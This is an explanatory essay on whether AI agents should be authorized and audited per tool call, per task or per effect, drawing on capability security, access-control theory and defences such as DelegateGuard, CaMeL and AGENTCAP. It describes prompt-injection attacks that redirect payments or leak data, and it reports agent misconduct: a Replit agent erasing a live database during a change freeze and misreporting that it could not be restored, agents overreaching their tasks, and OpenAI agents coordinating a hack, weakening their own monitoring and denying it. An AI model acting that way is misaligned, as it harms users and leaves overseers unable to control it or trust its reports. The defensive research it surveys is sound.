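# Tool calls, tasks or effects: choosing the unit for authorizing and auditing AI agents

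## What is being approved when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading a mailbox, editing a file, running a program or moving money. Whoever deploys one has to decide beforehand what it may do without asking, and needs a way to find out afterwards what it did. The unit of approval and review can be each request the agent makes, the whole job, or the changes the job leaves in the world. When nothing unusual happens, these are three descriptions of the same work and the choice makes no difference. But they differ often enough that security researchers disagree about which one an approval should cover.

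### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. *How tool use works*, developer documentation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes how that text leads to action. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. If the model needs a tool to answer a user's request, it writes a structured call that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The program around the model reads the call, runs the operation using code the model never receives, and adds the output to the conversation. The model then either calls another tool, which repeats the process, or gives its final answer.

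Where that code runs affects who can intervene. Most tools run in the developer's own program, so the developer can inspect each request before the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer normally sees those requests and their results at the same time.

### Calls, effects and checks

A *tool call* is one request by an agent to a program outside the model, such as to read data, send an email or run a command. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to include both a harmless look-up and a bank transfer, because both need permission even though their consequences differ. A *trace* is the ordered record of the tool calls in one run of an agent. An *effect* is a change outside the model caused by one or more calls. Disclosing information is an effect, and one of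 the hardest to undo, because revoking access does not recall what a recipient already has (Zhou and Zhang, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026).

A *gate* is a check that can stop an action before it takes effect. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working gate on a platform for scientific computing. Agents there may read logs and documentation freely, but by default they must show the user every workflow they want to submit and wait for a yes or no, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. An *audit* examines, after the fact, what an agent did and whether it had permission. In *Faramesh*, a paper on a gate built by the author's own company, Fatmi (2026) insists on this distinction, arguing that monitoring software that records effects after execution cannot prevent them.

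A *local check* is a decision on one tool call, made without judging the rest of the run. The *global policy* is what the user or organisation permits for the task as a whole. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines both formally. A trace is a sequence of calls, t = a₁a₂…aₙ, and it is locally authorized if each call aᵢ passes its check in the system's state at that moment. The global policy, Φ, is a condition on the whole run, and in some cases on several runs compared with one another. These definitions don't guarantee that a locally authorized trace satisfies Φ.

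A *sandbox* confines running code to certain files, network connections and computing resources, whatever the agent requests. This limits the damage without judging the purpose of an action. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* uses the example of an agent that publishes student grades, where the operating system cannot check whether a grade is correct. It also could not check whether a payment assistant had chosen the right supplier, though it could keep the assistant out of the personnel files.

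### One run, described three ways

Suppose a manager tells an office assistant, an agent with access to the company's accounts and email, to pay this month's approved supplier invoices, with at most $500 per payment and $1,000 in total, and to email the suppliers their payment dates. Three invoices qualify: $420 to a stationer, $310 to a cleaning firm and $180 to a caterer. The assistant makes nine calls:

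1. List the invoices marked as approved for this month.
2. Look up the three suppliers' bank accounts and email addresses.
3. Pay the stationer $420.
4. Pay the cleaning firm $310.
5. Pay the caterer $180.
6. Read back the dates on which the bank will complete the payments.
7. Email the stationer its date.
8. Email the cleaning firm its date.
9. Email the caterer its date.

That list describes the run as a series of calls: three look-ups, three payments and three messages. The same run can be described as one task, which is the manager's instruction with its two limits. A local check can test each payment call against the $500 limit, but the $1,000 limit also depends on the other payments.

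The run can also be described by its effects. The company has $910 less, three suppliers have more, three invoices have moved from open to paid, and three people know when their money arrives. These effects do not correspond one to one with the calls, because a single payment changes the company's balance, the supplier's balance and the ledger. A look-up can also have an effect. If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, call 2 has sent the suppliers' bank details there. Zhou and Zhang treat that kind of transfer as a disclosure that needs permission separate from permission to read the record.

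### What a "yes" covers

If the manager approves call 5, the agent may make one request with particular inputs, which is to pay the caterer $180. That approval doesn't cover the emails or the other two suppliers. If the manager approves the task, the agent may take any route to the goal within the limits, including steps the manager never sees. If the manager approves the effects, the agent may produce a particular outcome, with specific amounts in specific accounts and specific people informed, by any route.

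Small changes during the run show the difference. Suppose the manager has already approved everything in the original run, but at only one level.

| What changes | Yes to the calls | Yes to the task | Yes to the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's payment tool fails, and the assistant makes the same payments through the accounting system | Ask again | Covered | Covered |
| The company approves a fourth invoice, for $60, while the assistant is working | Ask again | Covered | Ask again |
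| The cleaning firm's bank account changes in the supplier directory, and the payment call names only the supplier | Covered | Unclear: the instruction did not mention accounts | Ask again |

In the last row, the call the software runs matches the one the manager approved character for character, but the money goes somewhere else. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* names this failure stale consent, meaning that an approved call has a different effect because something it refers to has changed since the approval.

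Zhou and Zhang distinguish grants from approvals. A *grant* delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an *approval* is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. The manager's instruction about the invoices is a grant, while a click on "pay the caterer $180" is an approval. Several calls can carry out one approved decision, so a new call does not always require a new approval. But two routes to the same paid invoice may open different files and send data to different companies, so permission for one route need not extend to the other.

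Designers of real systems have not settled on one kind of approval. The UT Austin lecture teaches that approval binds one exact effect in one exact state, "never a goal". AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases made by agents, allows two kinds. If the user is present, they see the finished checkout and approve it. If the user is absent, the agent assembles and signs a checkout under constraints that the user signed earlier, and the merchant tests it against each constraint. In both cases the merchant receives an exact checkout to verify, and the signed authorizations and receipts for that transaction serve as the evidence in a dispute.

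The absent user in AP2 therefore gives permission at one level, and any later review happens at another. The same could happen with the invoice run. The manager might approve the task once, and an accountant might then audit it against the bank statement, which records effects but not the agent's calls. Or the manager might approve each payment separately, and the accountant might ask at the end of the month whether the run as a whole was what the company wanted.

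The choice of unit can change an audit's verdict. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that when agents handled simulated airline customer service, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool raising an error, so someone reading the transcript would have seen no errors. The benchmark makes such failures more likely because some of its tools deliberately execute any well-formed request, including those that the airline's written policy forbids. An agent's own account is even weaker evidence than the transcript. In a July 2025 case recounted in the UT Austin lecture, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a declared freeze on changes, then told its user that the data could not be restored, but the restore worked.

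### Four sources of trouble

Any unit of approval has to work even when the agent goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about a coding agent, distinguishes four reasons why agents go wrong.

The most familiar failures are honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or the invoice assistant might confuse two suppliers with similar names. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was.

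An agent can also overreach when it understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would accept. For example, the assistant might find a fifth invoice, unapproved and due tomorrow, and mark it approved to spare the company a late fee. Anthropic's log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. It also includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, which Anthropic counts as overreach but which could as easily count as a mistake.

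Text in a file, web page or tool result can also redirect the agent from the user's task to an attacker's, which is called *prompt injection*. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction for any assistant that reads it to send the money to a new account. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that agents are vulnerable because they currently tend to combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into one input, with no clear separation. This is hard to avoid in the agent loop because every tool result goes back into the conversation from which the model chooses its next step.

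Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as borrowed authority. The invoice's author has no right to move the company's money, but the assistant does, and the planted text gets the assistant to use that right. The resulting call need not look suspicious. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues note in *AIRGuard* (2026) that the harmful step is often an ordinary action that becomes unsafe because an attacker has steered it. Still, an agent cannot ignore everything it reads, or it could not pay an invoice at all. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish information that may settle a choice within the grant, such as a supplier's entry in a trusted directory, from information that would enlarge the grant. Prompt injection is not used only by criminals. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. It had sent them as a measure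 against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

Last, an agent may pursue aims of its own. Anthropic's post reports that the company did not see this in practice, but evidence from OpenAI has since made it harder to dismiss. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. Motive is often hard to establish from conduct, and this behavior could be overreach or something worse.

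Anthropic's remedy in all four cases is to block the action, whatever produced it. To apply it, a designer must first decide what counts as the action.

### Three positions and five questions

Surapani and colleagues and *Before the Tool Call* (2026) both place the authorization decision at each tool call, before it runs. Others would authorize the task or sequence because, as *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues, the same call can be acceptable after one history and forbidden after another. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* argues that approval should attach to the change the system will actually commit.

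Five questions divide them:

- How can steps that each have permission add up to a result that does not?
- What do people and automated reviewers in fact catch when they look at calls, at plans or at outcomes?
- Can anyone know an effect, and hold it fixed, before it happens?
- Where does one action end and the next begin, when a single command can contain several others and one agent can hand work to another?
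- What must a record contain for someone to establish later what the agent did and who allowed it?

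## The case for checking every tool call

Because a model acts only through tool calls, a gate that checks every call covers every way an agent can go wrong, from making a mistake to following a planted instruction. This argument long predates language models and comes from research on multi-user computers. Its most developed form is *capability security*, which limits what a program can do by limiting which references it holds.

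### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, proposed eight design principles. *Least privilege* means that every program and user works with only the rights the job requires. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They also wanted systems to refuse access by default, because a mistake in a rule that grants access usually locks out someone who should get in and who then complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access usually lets someone in unnoticed.

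Under least privilege, the invoice assistant could read the approved invoices, pay three suppliers and email them, but could not open the personnel files or add a supplier to the directory. Under complete mediation, the gate would examine the caterer's payment even though two payments had just passed through the same tool. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because if someone's authority changes in the meantime, the system has to update the remembered result. A manager's approval of a whole task is a remembered check of this kind. It may be hours old when the last call runs, and by then the assistant has read a lot of text written by other people.

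### The confused deputy

Checking every access does not help if the check tests the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on the use of language features to a file in SYSX named STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because of the license, the operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing, and the debugging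 output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system had checked the access, and the compiler had the right to write there, but the user did not. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Such a program is called a *confused deputy*.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but somebody might have the right to write to that directory. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or choose between its two authorities. That would have saved the billing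 records, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting.

An AI agent is more vulnerable than the compiler because the author of an invoice it reads can supply whole instructions, while the compiler's user could supply only a file name.

### Joining the name to the right

A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it whenever it writes statistics. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. Someone with no right to write to BILL has no capability for it to give, and so cannot start the attack.

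Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, contrast this with the more common access control list, which records beside each file who may use it. With such a list, a program refers to the file by name and the right to use it comes from somewhere else, which makes the Tymshare mistake possible. They use the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. Many agents work this way. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) note in *AGENTCAP* that an agent's credentials often remain valid for an entire session, whichever call it makes next. A capability version of the invoice assistant would hold three payment references, each good for one supplier's account. The assistant could not turn an account number planted in an invoice into a payment.

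Programs can also pass capabilities to one another, and designers rely on *attenuation*, which means passing on a capability with fewer rights than one holds. A program that can read and write a file might give a helper a reference that only reads it. Taking access back is harder, but a construction from 1974 makes it possible. Miller and colleagues use it to rebut the belief, held by many researchers, that capability systems could not revoke access. Alice wants to let Bob use a resource, so she gives him a reference to a forwarder that relays his requests, and she keeps the ability to turn it off. When she does, Bob loses access, and so does anyone to whom he passed the reference, because their requests go through the same forwarder.

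### Permission and authority

The theory behind per-call checking covers indirect effects as well as individual steps. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes *permission*, what a program may do directly to the things it can reach, from *authority*, every effect it can bring about, including through other programs. In Miller's example, Alice may write to a system's password file and Bob may not, but Bob may send Alice messages. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority over the password file without permission to write to it.

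A list of permissions would report, correctly, that Bob cannot write to the file. Miller therefore classes any analysis based on permissions alone as unsafe. But nobody can in general calculate a program's eventual authority (EA) exactly, because it depends on how every program along the way will behave. A designer can still calculate sets that are certain to contain it:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

TA is the bound you get from the network of references alone by assuming that every program will misuse whatever it can reach. It is safe and easy to compute, but it rules out many arrangements that would be harmless. BA is tighter because it also uses what the designer knows about how some of the programs behave. If "Bob writes to the password file" is absent from either bound, Bob cannot do it by any sequence of messages the model covers. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues,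 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds.

The system checks each call, but designers choose which capabilities to hand out in order to limit whole sequences of calls. Suppose the invoice assistant cannot edit the ledger but can message a bookkeeping agent that edits it on request. The assistant then has authority over the ledger, and a designer who counts only the assistant's own tools will miss this. Miller remarks that Saltzer and Schroeder's "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

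The tighter bound is harder to use with language models because it depends on knowing how some programs behave. Few designers would vouch for a model's behavior after it has read email from strangers. The cautious approach is to treat the model as hostile and rely on the ordinary software around it, whose behavior people can inspect. Most recent agent designs take this approach.

### Exposing a tool is not authorizing its use

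Many developers limit an agent by choosing which tools to give it. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that this is not enough. Giving an agent a refund tool permits it to issue refunds in general, but does not establish that it may issue a particular refund, of a particular amount, to a particular account. Input validation does not solve this, because an attacker's account number is as correctly formatted as a supplier's.

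Mellafe Zuvic examined specific versions of the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building agents, and of the agent toolkit from Stripe, a payment company. All three let a developer restrict which tools or actions are available. By default, none checked the values in each call against a policy and refused calls that failed. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's remote service, which Mellafe Zuvic did not examine, may have its own. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default path carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account.

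The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that runs between the model and the tools. It refuses a call unless the operator's policy lists the tool, restricted inputs such as account numbers match approved values, and any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling. If the policy requires it, the call must also include a key that guards against repeating the same operation. If an error occurs, ScopeGate refuses the call. No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an attacker who could corrupt the call could then corrupt the policy too.

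ScopeGate refused the redirected payout, all 48 prepared bypass attempts, and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. These were small tests run by the system's own author. They exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which accepted an amount that was not a number because it rejected only amounts that compared as greater than the ceiling, so checking every call relies heavily on the checking code being correct.

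### DelegateGuard: permission that shrinks as it passes on

ScopeGate judges calls against fixed rules. Agents also hand work to other agents, and the right to act travels with the work. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply capabilities and attenuation to this problem. Trusted software first turns the user's task into a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant and p is its purpose. L is the set of data labels the agent may handle, such as "confidential contract", and O is the set of operations it may perform. S is the set of permitted *sinks*, the places where data or a change may end up. The number d limits how many more times the grant can pass down a chain of agents, and r records whether someone has revoked it. A capability c is an unforgeable identifier tied to one grant. When an agent proposes an action, a monitor outside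 the model allows it only if six conditions hold. Applied to call 5 of the invoice run, the $180 payment to the caterer, the test might look like this:

| Condition | In the manager's grant | In call 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the capability | Invoice assistant | Invoice assistant |
| The purpose falls within the granted purpose | invoices | invoices/pay |
| The operation is in O | Read, pay, email | Pay |
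| The data labels are all in L | Approved invoices, supplier details | Approved invoices, supplier details |
| The sink is in S | Three suppliers' accounts and email addresses | The caterer's account |
| Nobody has revoked this grant or one above it | Active | Active |

Every condition holds, so the payment goes ahead. If planted text changes the destination to an attacker's account, the sink condition fails. If the manager cancels the job after call 4, the last condition fails.

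But a per-call check catches only violations that show up in the things it compares. If the assistant pays the caterer $480, the test still passes because a grant has no field for amounts. ScopeGate with a $500 ceiling would also allow the payment, unless the operator had listed the approved amounts. Neither test keeps the running total needed to enforce the manager's $1,000 limit.

If the assistant hands the three emails to a helper, the helper receives a grant of its own, G_c, which the monitor will create from the assistant's grant, G_p, only if

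purpose(G_c) ⪯ purpose(G_p), L_c ⊆ L_p, O_c ⊆ O_p, S_c ⊆ S_p and d_c < d_p.

The symbol ⪯ means "the same as or part of". The helper might be allowed to send email to three addresses and nothing else. It cannot get the power to pay from the assistant, and it cannot create another helper with more rights than its own. Revoking a grant also revokes everything below it. This matters because agent systems often queue work, so a helper may start its job after the user has canceled the task. By induction, every data movement the monitor allows traces back to the user through an unbroken chain of active grants.

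Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows. In 45 cases, they planted instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents to cause one of three kinds of violation. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every one, which was certain in advance because each action was outside the grant or came after its revocation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that designers cannot rely on a model to refuse than that DelegateGuard works, though both models tested were small.

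A more demanding test used 90 multi-turn runs, half of them attacked, in which agents exchanged free-form messages, received the reasons for refusals and could try again. Without restrictions, 38 of the 45 attacked runs leaked data (84.4%). With DelegateGuard, 9 did (20%), and the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks. All nine leaks came from code review, one of five workflows, where each of the nine attacked runs leaked data.

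A further comparison used scripted agents in 450 complete runs:

| Protection | Attacked runs that leaked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of permitted sinks | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which labels may reach which sinks | 20% | 100% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |
| Scan of outgoing text for the secret | 0% | 20% |

On leaks alone, DelegateGuard's capability machinery did no better than a fixed list. In separate tests, it stopped all ten actions that the fixed list allowed. Five were by agents whose task the user had already canceled, and five would have sent the wrong data to a permitted sink.

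The monitor also enforces a bad grant as written. When the researchers added one unnecessary external address to the grant "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Whoever writes the grant still has to work out what the task needs, and complete mediation doesn't help with that.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the plan

DelegateGuard lets the model read hostile text and then checks what the model proposes. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), keeps hostile text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's two models. The first, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. That program fixes the *control flow*: which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. The second,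 quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material. It has no tools and can only return values, such as an account number, which an interpreter stores in the program's variables without showing them to the planner.

A planted instruction therefore cannot add a step to the program. It can still corrupt the *data flow*, the values that pass through the planned steps. If the planner has written "pay the account named in the invoice", a false account number in the invoice will send the payment to the attacker without any new step. So CaMeL tags each value with its *provenance*, or where it came from, and a list of who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. The designers call these tags capabilities, although a tag describes a value and does not by itself grant the right to use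 a resource. In the invoice example, a policy could accept account numbers from the company's supplier directory and refuse any that came from the text of an invoice.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL gave much better security on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, than filtering the available tools or marking untrusted text, while completing modestly fewer tasks. The paper also shows that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together, even if each follows its own rules. In the experiment, a coordinating agent obtained the details of job applicants from a database agent, had its own quarantined model summarize them, and passed the summary to a notification agent inside an ordinary request. Although the first two agents had treated the database text as untrusted, the notification agent treated the whole request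 as its user's instruction. As a result, an instruction planted in the database reached the notification agent's planner, which added an email to an outsider.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are very close, so the main argument for the repair is the vulnerability already demonstrated. Multi-CaMeL also completes fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

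Other successors examine the design's limits. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the separation to agents that operate a computer directly, and notes that the guarantee holds only while the quarantined model has no control over which steps the agent takes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points to programs in which CaMeL fails to tag a value because the run skipped the branch that would have tagged it. It also objects to building the two-model split into the architecture.

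Nikolaou and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to any gate on calls. CaMeL checks each call separately, as it happens. If a security team requires its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes, an agent that forgets a ticket makes no forbidden call for the gate to refuse. In the invoice run, the gate would also miss the omission if the assistant never told the caterer when it would be paid. Nikolaou and colleagues' own system examines the planner's whole program before any tool runs.

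### Checks that remember

A gate can partly meet that objection by keeping a record of the run. AGENTCAP, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, requires a fresh, signed permit for each proposed call. In its banking example, a permit to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent can get one only if it already holds a valid permit to look up the balance and the recipient is supported by trusted material, such as the user's own request. The policy can also forbid an agent from holding two particular permits in the same session. The gate still checks each call, but the result also depends on what else the agent has done.

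On AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases, this reduced the attack success rate from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4, while the share of unattacked tasks that the agent completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded aimed only at the text of the agent's answer, which involves no tool call. Others used inputs that the policy did not protect, or values from a source that nobody had labeled as untrusted. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers could see the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the policies. Writing policies would be harder for an organization whose staff ask for new things every week. Every check the researchers timed took less than a fifth of a millisecond, so speed is not an obstacle.

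### Permitted recipients

Tran-Truong and colleagues concede one limit, which they prove as Proposition 1. It applies to any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but ignores the content and amount of data in a message. If such a monitor permits a sink that outsiders can observe, some run delivers secret content through that sink with the monitor's approval.

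The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits. If we replace its content with a secret and leave everything the monitor examines unchanged, the monitor must return the same result. It therefore permits the secret too, and anyone watching the sink can read it.

This accounts for the nine leaks in code review. The agent's job was to post a review comment that outsiders could read, so an attacker only needed to get the confidential details of a vulnerability into it. The invoice run has the same weakness. The manager wants the assistant to email the caterer, which is outside the company. If one label covers all the payment records, the monitor can't distinguish the email the manager wanted from one that also includes what the cleaning firm earns. Finer labels would help if they stayed attached to the information while a model rewrote it.

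The reply is to add a check on content. In the comparison of protections, scanning all outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak but let the agents complete only a fifth of their legitimate tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore propose reading content only at sinks that outsiders can observe, and leaving the rest to capabilities. They have not built this combination, but a smaller test gives some reason for optimism. The scan wrongly blocked four of five legitimate messages, and all four were going to the user or to an internal record, where the proposal would not scan. The harder problem is recognizing a secret, because a real vulnerability can be described in any number of ways. The scan in these tests looked only for a known marker that the researchers had planted.

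## The case for approving a whole task or plan

Checking each call separately works well for rules about single actions, such as a ban on payments above $500. But many of the rules that protect companies from fraud and error concern sequences. For example, a company should pay a supplier only if one employee ordered the goods, another confirmed that they arrived, and the invoice matched both. Otherwise the payment is wrong, even if the amount, recipient and payer are all acceptable. Accountants used such rules long before computers, and from the late 1980s security researchers turned them into a theory of access control in which a step is legitimate only as part of a procedure.

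### Well-formed transactions and separation of duty

Early computer security followed military practice and focused mainly on keeping secrets from people without clearance. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses care more about keeping their records correct, and that they do so in two ways.

One is the *well-formed transaction*, a procedure that changes data only in ways that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every payment needs a matching entry elsewhere in the ledger, so a clerk who alters a single figure leaves the books unbalanced. Under Clark and Wilson's model, users therefore cannot edit protected records directly. They have to run certified programs, and the system checks each use against a list of triples, each naming a user, a program and the records the program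 may touch for that user. A user who may run a program cannot necessarily use it on every record it can reach. At Tymshare, no triple would have listed the billing file for an ordinary user running the compiler.

The other is *separation of duty*, which divides a procedure among several people so that nobody can commit a fraud alone. Clark and Wilson's example is a purchase, which involves authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the invoice and authorizing the payment. An employee who did all four could order from a fictitious company and pay it. The books would still balance, and only someone who checked the warehouse would find that nothing had arrived.

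### One payment, two histories

Suppose the invoice assistant's company decides that whoever changes a supplier's bank details may not release the next payment to that supplier. The rule prevents one party from redirecting a payment and then sending it. Compare two runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier step | A bookkeeper changes the cleaning firm's account | The assistant changes the cleaning firm's account |
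| Later call | The assistant pays the cleaning firm $310 | The assistant pays the cleaning firm $310 |
| Under the rule | Allowed | Forbidden |

Both runs end in the same call, c = (assistant, pay, cleaning firm, $310). Any check that looks only at c must return the same answer both times, so it either refuses the legitimate payment or allows the forbidden one. This is a simple case of Pandey and colleagues' finding that permission for each step does not imply permission for the whole.

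A gate could check who last changed the account, much as AGENTCAP looks up earlier permits, but only if someone had already decided that the edit and the payment belong to one procedure. The company could instead forbid the assistant to edit any bank details, which is simpler and safer where practical. In a small office, though, the assistant may need to edit details for some suppliers and pay others, and then only the history shows which job it has done for this supplier.

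### Past access limits future access

The *Chinese Wall*, a rule from financial consulting, applies the same idea to reading. An analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans may not advise its competitor. In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this into a rule that a computer could enforce. They group files by company, and companies into classes of competitors. The system records which files each person has opened. When someone requests a file r, the system grants it only if, for every file c that the person has already opened,

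company(c) = company(r) or class(c) ≠ class(r).

A new analyst may therefore open any file. An analyst who first opens Oil Company A's files can still open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had opened Oil Company B's files first, the system would refuse Oil Company A's instead.

Brewer and Nash add a rule against indirect leaks. Suppose one analyst can open the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and a colleague can open those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the analyst copies Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, the colleague can read a competitor's secrets without opening a forbidden file. The rule therefore stops people from writing to one company's files while they can read another company's data, unless that data is disguised to hide its source.

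Brewer and Nash thought the military model, which compares labels on people and files, could not express this policy. If an analyst fell ill and management wanted a colleague to take over, the labels would not show whether the colleague had already opened a competitor's files. Sandhu (1992) disputed their claim in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* and used labels to enforce the policy. But those labels have to change as people read files, so they still record what each person has read.

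Anyone who applies these rules to agents must decide what counts as one party. Brewer and Nash apply their rule to the human user, because if each program counted as a separate reader, a user could open two competitors' files through two programs. An assistant could get around separation of duty in the same way, by telling a helper agent to change the bank details and then making the payment itself.

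### Permissions that open and close with the task

Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, took the signature on a paper form as their model for computer permissions. One of several entitled people signs, the signature allows certain actions, and after a time it lapses. Most computer permissions, by contrast, stay on until an administrator removes them, and allow any number of uses. Thomas and Sandhu therefore add two items to the usual description of a permission:

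P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

S, O and A are the traditional subjects, objects and actions. U records how many uses remain and how long the permission is valid. AS is the *authorization-step* that the permission belongs to, and each step is the equivalent of one signature.

In the invoice run, the manager's approval would be an authorization-step that activates three payment permissions, each valid for one use. Paying the stationer uses up the stationer's permission, so a repeated call fails. If the manager learns of a billing dispute, they can put the approval on hold, which disables the remaining permissions without canceling them, and reinstate it later. After the last use, or if the manager revokes it, the approval becomes invalid and its permissions end too, so no administrator has to remove them.

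Designers can also link steps by requiring one to come before another, forbidding two from being valid at the same time, or making one valid only while another is. For example, the payment approval might depend on a check of the supplier's bank details, so that withdrawing the check also disables the payment. Because the system records who granted each step, it can enforce separation of duty while the task is running. Thomas and Sandhu were still building a prototype when they published, so their paper has no evidence on how hard such rules are to write and maintain.

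### When nobody may finish the task

Each rule about earlier steps narrows the choice of people for later ones. Too many such rules can make a task impossible to complete, even though every step has someone entitled to do it. The *workflow satisfiability problem* is to determine whether any valid assignment of people to steps exists.

Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, illustrate it with a purchase that has six steps and eight users:

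| Step | Users who may do it | Rule about earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the order | 1, 2 | None |
| 2. Approve the order | 2, 3 | Not the person who did step 1 |
| 3. Sign for the goods | 1, 3 | The person who did step 1 |
| 4. Create the payment | 3, 4 | Not the person who did step 1 |
| 5. Countersign for the goods | 3, 4, 5, 8 | Not the person who did step 3 |
| 6. Approve the payment | 5, 6, 7 | Not the person who did step 4 |

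Users 1, 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 can complete the steps in that order. But steps 1 and 3 need the same person, and only user 1 is authorized for both. If user 1 is ill, every step still has an authorized user, but the company cannot complete the purchase. Even when everyone is at work, a gate that checks only the order-creation step will let user 2 create the order, because user 2 is authorized to do so, and then nobody is allowed to sign for the goods.

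According to *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017), an administrator at a company in this position can either grant someone an extra permission, which breaks the policy, or cancel the task, which interrupts the business. It is better to check beforehand that a valid assignment exists, and that one would still exist if some people were absent.

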